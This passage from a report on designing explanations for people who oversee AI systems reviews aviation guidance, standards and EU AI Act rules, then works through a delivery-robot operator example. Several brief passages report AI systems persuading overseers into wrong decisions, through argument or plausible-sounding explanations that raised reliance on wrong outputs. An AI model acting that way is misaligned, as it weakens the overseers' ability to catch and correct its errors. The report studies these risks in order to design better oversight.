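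The guidance distinguishes explanations for developers and investigators from "operational" explanations for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. The table paraphrases the guidance's objectives for operational explanations.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out what explanation each relevant output needs |
| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous |
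| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Set the timing to suit the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on operations |
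| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation, or more detail, on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond to warnings about low confidence or unfamiliar conditions |
| EXP-19 | Warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

EXP-12 is close to informativeness as defined here, because its test is whether an explanation helps the user assess the system's decision. The guidance gives examples of what such an explanation might contain: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-off it made, and the sources of its data. None of these is required, so the designer still has to decide what to leave out.

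EASA's guidance sensibly recommends concise explanations when time is short and allows more detailed ones when workload is low. Novices may need more detail than experts. EASA also suggests that users who trust the system might accept less detail, while those with low trust might want more. Tailoring detail to trust in this way could give the least information to the people most likely to accept a wrong output. The RoboLeader and adaptable display experiments also suggest that neither operators' trust nor the level of detail they choose is a good indicator of what they need.

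The guidance is more specific about timing, advising that a system should tell the user beforehand if an action will affect the operation. For example, it should tell an aircraft's crew before lowering the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. The "car will drive on" label suggested earlier also announces an action in advance. In an emergency, it may be better to explain afterwards. The guidance also counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", which they can use when there is no time to read.

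Users can request more detail under EXP-16, but this helps only if they know something is missing. EXP-19 partly makes up for this by requiring the system to warn users about unsafe conditions without being asked. The guidance also calls for an indication of confidence based on measurement or an estimate of uncertainty. It does not specify how well the indication must distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, although its usefulness depends on this.

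Validity matters most for soundness, but EXP-17 is a single sentence and, unlike most of the objectives, has no suggested means of compliance, so a British project has had to supply its own. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital* (2026) describes AI agents that direct traffic in a simulation of UK airspace. The project would show controllers the agents' plans in a format that imitates the strips they already use, and have people assess the agents' planning. Controllers could then tell whether a plan makes sense, but not whether the agent will follow it. Comparing the plans with the simulation's logs would help to check that.

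Under the guidance, systems that collaborate closely with a person should be much more interactive. The system should propose alternatives, argue for them, accept a rejection and respond to the user's arguments. It should also detect a poor human decision in an urgent situation and offer help. This could prevent accidents when the person is wrong and the system is right, but a system that argues well could also talk a pilot out of a correct decision. The guidance lists overreliance as an error that AI is likely to cause, and in the loan study, overreliance was worst among people who conversed with a language model.

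In the guidance, "accessibility" means offering another way to communicate when one of the user's senses is unavailable, which is narrower than its meaning in the AI Act. A system might speak to a pilot whose hands are on the controls, and switch to text when the radio is busy. The same alternatives could help some disabled operators, but the guidance does not require developers to test them for that purpose.

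### The next version of the aviation rules

In June 2026, the agency published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments closing on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds guidance on "advanced automation", in which the user may be far away or absent, and covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning. This extension matters for fleet supervision because the second issue gives the example of an operator who oversees many drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, but leaves detailed guidance for such jobs to later work. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the third issue as proposed.

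EASA is drafting binding rules separately from the concept paper. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements, as its consultation page explains. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Until the EU adopts final rules, a developer can use the concept paper's objectives as a checklist but can't assume that meeting them will be enough for approval.

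### Voluntary standards

IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, in 2022. It sets separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft scale for users:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
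| 1 | Documents that explain the system's general principles and give examples of its behaviour |
| 2 | Interactive training, such as a simulation |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and the context |

The scale is practical because an inspector can check whether a system offers each feature, and a buyer can specify a level in a contract. It specifies interactivity in more detail than Article 14 does. But a higher level is not necessarily better for a monitor. Level 4 describes a what-if tool, which may not help a monitor catch errors, and a continuous explanation could overload someone who has other screens to watch. The scale also does not measure how well users understand the explanations.

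The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose that an explainable system should:

1. give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
2. make them understandable to the people they are for (meaningful);
3. reflect correctly how it produced the output (explanation accuracy);
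4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident (knowledge limits).

The third principle closely resembles soundness, and the second covers part of accessibility. The fourth is especially relevant to monitors, who need to know when a system has reached its limits. None of the principles requires that users be able to question or correct the system, and the report sets no thresholds.

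The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published two newer technical specifications. ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, describes the purposes that explanations serve for different groups and methods for achieving them. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers control, including how to observe a system's state and hand control from the system to a person. A designer has to connect the guidance on explanation with the guidance on intervention. ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight, was still a draft in 2025.

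### How well must a monitor understand?

Critics of Article 14 object that a duty to enable oversight means little without a way to measure its success. Suppose overseers catch 90% of errors with one provider's exam-grading system and 30% with another's, at the same rate of false alarms. Both providers could claim to have enabled people to interpret the output correctly, and the article sets no figure that an inspector could use to dispute either claim. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem. Inspectors can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a manual, a confidence display and a stop button, but they need a test with people to find out whether overseers notice errors and use the button.

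A common argument is that the detail belongs in technical standards, because a law that covers exam graders and border checks can't sensibly set one hit rate for both, and standards bodies can revise a test more easily than legislators can amend an Act. The EU has partly adopted this reasoning. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for postponing the high-risk rules was to give companies access to standards that translate the legal requirements into concrete processes. The European standards bodies have been drafting one such standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises a standard like this, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

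The reply is convincing about where the detail should go, but it answers the criticism only if the standard includes a measure of understanding. If the standard only required providers to document how they considered their users, inspectors would be no better off. It could instead require each provider to choose an acceptable false alarm rate and a minimum hit rate for its own system in advance, test people who resemble the future overseers, and report the results in the instructions.

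Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, using predefined metrics and thresholds, for compliance with requirements that include Article 14 on human oversight. One could read this as a duty to test whether overseers can do what Article 14 lists. But Article 9 does not mention tests with overseers, and a provider might argue that the thresholds concern only the system's technical performance.

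The deployer would also need to repeat at least part of the provider's test under its own working conditions.

### Involving operators and testing their comprehension

The AI Act does not require providers to involve overseers in design. Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct, encourages stakeholder participation. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that will affect them at work, but it does not give them a say in the interface.

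The aviation guidance goes much further. Under its objective CO-05, developers should document how they collect and use end users' input. The guidance suggests involving users' representatives in planning, design, validation, verification and approval. Another objective, HF-26, calls for user-centred design and rigorous testing with as broad a range of expected users as possible. An approval authority could therefore ask for evidence that users were involved. That evidence would not show that their input changed anything, and the guidance does not require a comparison with a display designed without them.

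EASA also comes close to requiring a test of comprehension. To prevent misunderstandings between a person and an AI system, developers should use trials to show that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's situation awareness, which requires finding out what users think is happening. The two could match and still be wrong, because the person and the system may both have missed the same aircraft. A system that communicates in spoken language should also detect signs that the user has misunderstood a message, such as an inappropriate response.

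Regulators of medical devices have more experience testing what users know. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing devices with representative users when mistakes could cause serious harm. The agency also advises testers to ask users questions when safe use depends on knowledge that can't be observed directly. Testers of the hospital program might ask radiologists what the note about patient movement implies for an alarm. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, which is enough to find common misunderstandings but too few to measure a hit rate precisely.

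## Setting the three requirements together for one job

Laws and standards leave designers and employers to decide how much an explanation should contain, what monitors can ask and how to present the explanation. Designers can work out most of this from the job by listing the interventions available to the monitor, the decisions behind them, the information each decision requires and the time allowed.

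### From the job to the information it requires

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) offers a method based on Endsley's goal-directed task analysis. The designer lists a person's goals and sub-goals, then the decisions each sub-goal involves. For each decision, the designer lists what the person needs to know about what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next or would do in other conditions.

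Sanneman and Shah give the example of a rover that searches for water on another planet while an engineer and a scientist monitor it. The engineer needs to know how much charge the battery has, how much power the drive to the next site will take, and whether the battery will last through the drive and the scientific work there. A skilled engineer might calculate the third of these from other information, but they recommend showing it directly when the calculation is complex or time is short. The scientist doesn't need most of this information and shouldn't have to read it.

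This method starts from what a person has to decide, whereas the transparency model behind many of the military experiments classifies what an agent could reveal. Starting from the decision also gives designers a reason to leave information out. Sanneman and Shah illustrate the method but don't test whether it leads to better displays.

A newer template by Gaube and colleagues adds to the method by having designers record the system's known failure modes, the overseer's authority, and when and how the overseer can intervene. This record is useful because information that can't affect any available intervention should be left off a busy screen. Another newer framework, by Mangold and colleagues, bases design goals on users' expertise in AI instead. Its goals for novices are responsible use, acceptance and usability, while performance is a goal for people who analyse data. Most remote operators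 would count as novices, yet the purpose of their job is to perform well at catching errors.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, propose explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" and, where appropriate, prioritize contextual plausibility over strict correspondence with the algorithm. They developed the idea partly from fieldwork with six nursing staff in German home care, where an explanation may also have to teach someone about the work. This approach is a poor fit for a monitor because a plausible justification of a wrong action makes the error harder to notice.

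There is some direct evidence of what experts want in displays for remote vehicle operation. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to rate 57 display elements from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). The four who considered remote assistance gave the vehicle's predicted path an average of 1.75 for the period when the operator is helping. They rated explanations and confidence scores below 1 at every stage, so the researchers left both out of their prototype. Four people is a very small sample, and they were rating permanent displays, not messages that appear with an alert. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, adopted requirements from earlier research, including emphasising the reason for a takeover.

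### Conflicts among the requirements

More detailed explanations usually take people longer to use. In the experiment on student dropout by Spillner and colleagues, people took 1.9 times as long over their second decision when the AI's explanation highlighted important features as when there was no explanation. They took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. But explanations don't always slow people down. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people with explanations spent 3.55 minutes on each scenario and people without them 3.68, perhaps because the explanations saved them some work. Layout also affects speed. In *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small screens, people acted sooner with structured explanations than with unstructured ones, though still later than with none.

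An interactive explanation can start short and give detail on request, but only if the short version shows the monitor when to ask for more. Suppose two of every 25 alerts come with a wrong plan, and a monitor without that cue opens the full explanation for five of the 25 at random. Each wrong plan then has only a one-in-five chance of being among those opened.

Deferring detail also makes informativeness depend on accessibility. If operators must hover over an icon with a mouse to see the full explanation, an operator who can't use a mouse gets only the summary, even though the system nominally offers everyone the same explanation.

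The requirements can also support each other. Short lines with fixed labels help someone who uses a screen magnifier, and they help everyone else find the important line quickly.

### A remote operator with 25 alerts an hour

Some delivery robots are moving from remote drivers to autonomy. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026) describes one that can use streets and bike lanes where the law allows. The example here is an invented company with similar vehicles. When the software can't resolve a situation, the vehicle stops and sends an operator an alert with a proposed plan. Each operator receives 25 alerts an hour. There is no public figure to compare this with, because none of the seven driverless vehicle companies that Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene (*Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers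 for autonomous vehicles*, Axios, 2026).

| Intervention | Decision behind it | Information needed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vehicle where it is | Is it safe there, and is it in anyone's way? | Its position and live video | 20 seconds |
| Approve the plan | Is the path clear and legal? | What the software detected, the path, and what the cameras can't see | 1 minute |
| Send it another way | Is a detour worth the delay? | Length of the detour, battery level, delivery time | 4 minutes |
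| Send a field worker | Is this impossible to solve remotely? | Faults, and distance to the nearest worker | 4 minutes |

If the vehicle is standing somewhere safe, the operator can keep it there and take up to four minutes over the plan.

A full explanation takes three minutes to read, so reading one for each of the 25 alerts in an hour would take 75 minutes. Reading a 20-second summary of every alert takes about 8 minutes, and reading full explanations of five alerts adds 15, for a total of about 23 minutes. If the operator also spends 40 seconds on each alert watching the video, deciding and acting, the total is 40 minutes.

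That looks comfortable, but alerts don't arrive at even intervals. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to consider both how much each message contains and how many messages a person can manage over time. A designer also has to allow for messages that arrive together. If alerts arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, queueing theory gives the average time before the operator opens one:

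wait = λ × (average of S²) ÷ 2(1 − ρ)

Here λ is the number of alerts per minute (25 ÷ 60), S is the minutes the operator spends on an alert, and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy (two thirds). S is 1 for 20 of the alerts and 4 for the five with full explanations, so the average of S² is 4. The average wait is 2.5 minutes, but it would be 21 seconds if the operator never opened a full explanation. Most of the delay therefore comes from alerts that queue behind the five long ones.

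The designer can reduce the delay by dividing the full explanation into parts. If the delivery operator needs only one of three one-minute parts, the average wait falls to 40 seconds. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes a similar approach for air traffic controllers, who can open increasingly detailed explanations of a proposed runway sequence.

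### The written specification

The summary has to be short enough for slow readers. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), 39 people read texts under time limits. With 30 seconds, they averaged 192 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 56. At the average speed, a person can read 64 words in 20 seconds, but someone one standard deviation slower can read only 45. A limit of 40 words suits both. This summary has 33:

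> The vehicle has stopped because there is a van ahead with its hazard lights on. It plans to pass on the left, using 15 m of the cycle lane. It can't see the lane behind the van, and it has a known fault that makes it miss fast cyclists. If you don't reply, it will stay stopped.

The first line should report what the software detected, even if the detection is wrong. For *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues altered a real self-driving car's planning software so that its choices depended on human-readable concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed that the software was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car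 still stopped. A summary that omitted or replaced the false detection would have hidden the fault. An operator who has the live video beside the reported detection can quickly see the mismatch.

The rest of the specification follows from the table of interventions.

| Part of the display | Specification | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Five labelled lines, always in the same order, with at most 40 words and live video alongside | Informativeness |
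| Buttons | Each names its effect, such as "Approve: enters cycle lane" | Informativeness |
| Questions | One key each for "Show the last 10 seconds", "Why not wait?" and "How long is the detour?" | Interactivity |
| Full explanation | Three one-minute parts covering what the software detected, the alternatives it rejected, and past errors in similar places. The software recommends opening a part when the path enters a road or cycle lane that the cameras can't fully see | Interactivity |
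| Corrections | The operator can mark a false detection, which goes to the developers and does not change the vehicle's behaviour immediately | Interactivity |
| Presentation | Every function works from a keyboard, alerts have both a sound and a visible signal, text can be enlarged, and colour never carries meaning alone | Accessibility |

"Why not wait?" is on the list because, as Sanneman and Shah point out, people who ask why a system did something often have a particular alternative in mind. The designer can predict these alternatives from the interventions. The most common alternative here is leaving the vehicle where it is.

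Even with this specification, a blind person could not do the job as designed, because the operator has to check live video. The specification does cover operators who are deaf, have a colour vision deficiency or can't use a mouse. Some operators will still need more time. Someone using a screen magnifier might take 35 seconds to read each summary, which would raise the average wait from 40 seconds to about 70. The company could bring the wait back to about 40 seconds by sending that operator 19 alerts an hour instead of 25, without removing anything from the explanation.

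### Testing comprehension and error detection before use

The list of information needs also provides the questions for a test. As Sanneman and Shah advise, the company can use the frozen-simulation technique described earlier, with questions such as:

- What did the software detect?
- Why did the vehicle not continue?
- What will it do if you press "Approve"?

The simulation should run at the real pace of 25 alerts an hour, because people understand less of what they read when they have to hurry.

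Kenny and colleagues gave this kind of test to 100 people online, who watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the software's concepts, and the other saw information about the car's motion, so that both had something extra to read. When the car did something surprising, the group that saw the concepts gave better answers about what the software had perceived (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it acted (1.00) and what it would do in other conditions (0.61). The concepts made no significant difference when the car behaved as expected.

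Prediction improved least, but it is what an operator needs most when choosing a button. The delivery company should therefore score the third question separately and might require 90% of answers to be correct. Kenny and colleagues did not test whether people intervened correctly, so the company also needs to test whether operators detect errors.

That test must count wrong plans separately from correct ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

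Suppose 20 operators each work for five simulated hours and see two wrong plans an hour, for a total of 200 wrong plans. The company might require them to reject at least 85% of these and no more than 10% of the correct plans. A measured rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more because each operator's decisions resemble one another. A second group should do the same work with the video and the plan but no summary. If that group catches just as many errors, the summary isn't helping, even if both groups meet the requirement.

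### The same alerts at the end of a shift

Now suppose someone reviews the alerts after an eight-hour shift, when the vehicles are back at the depot. The reviewer can no longer stop a vehicle but can ask developers to fix a fault, ban a street from the map or change how operators work. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, this is systemic oversight.

| Setting | During the shift | After the shift |
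|---|---|---|
| What the person can change | One vehicle's next move | Software, maps and working rules |
| What each summary covers | One alert | All alerts with the same cause or place |
| Outcome | Unknown | Known for most alerts |
| Questions | Three fixed ones | Open questions and what-if tests |
| Error test | Does the operator reject wrong plans? | Does the reviewer find recurring faults? |

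Even without urgent alerts to handle, the reviewer would need ten hours to read the full explanations for a shift's 200 alerts, and could read only 20 in one hour. If a fault affected ten of the 200 alerts, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 66% of the time, but two or more only 26% of the time. A single case looks like an accident, so the reviewer would usually miss the pattern. Grouping the alerts by cause and place would make it much easier to see.

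The keyboard controls, the enlargeable text, the rule about colour and the requirement to report what the software detected stay the same. However, a reviewer is more likely to use maps and charts, which need text versions that give the actual values. A blind person might be able to do this job if the records describe the relevant video well enough, even though the live job requires sight.

### When there is no time for an adequate explanation

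Some decisions leave too little time for any useful explanation. If a cyclist will reach the vehicle in five seconds, a summary that takes ten seconds to read is useless. A shorter cue can sometimes be enough, especially if the operator has learned the system's weaknesses in training. But the operator still has to notice the cue, check it against the video and act. If this takes longer than the time available, the company has to change the job.

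More staff and fewer alerts both shorten the queue, as these estimates for the delivery company show.

| Arrangement | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One operator, 25 alerts an hour, five three-minute explanations | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| One operator, 15 alerts an hour, three three-minute explanations | 50 seconds |
| Two operators sharing 25 alerts an hour, five three-minute explanations | About 10 seconds |

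A second operator is expensive and will have long idle periods when attention may drift. Cutting alerts costs less, but the software has to choose which situations to handle alone. If it chose at random, a cut from 25 alerts to 15 would leave 40% of the wrong plans unreviewed by a human. A good filter would miss fewer, and the company would have to test it on past alerts, including those where the software was confident and wrong.

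Neither change helps with the cyclist, because the operator would still have only five seconds after opening the alert. Slowing the system down can help. The vehicle could stop earlier, while the cyclist is still far away, or wait in a safe place until the operator answers. This delays deliveries, and a stationary vehicle can itself be an obstacle. These drawbacks may be minor for a robot on a wide pavement, but a vehicle in moving traffic can't always stop safely.

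Where waiting is unsafe, an automatic safeguard has to act first. In the track tests by Kenny and colleagues, the car's planning software did not account for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit one. Each time, a separate backup system stopped the car when a collision was imminent. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that real-time human oversight may be infeasible in systems of many interacting AI models, so designers may need to set limits before deployment. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The delivery company should therefore not name the operator as the safeguard against a collision that only automatic braking can prevent.
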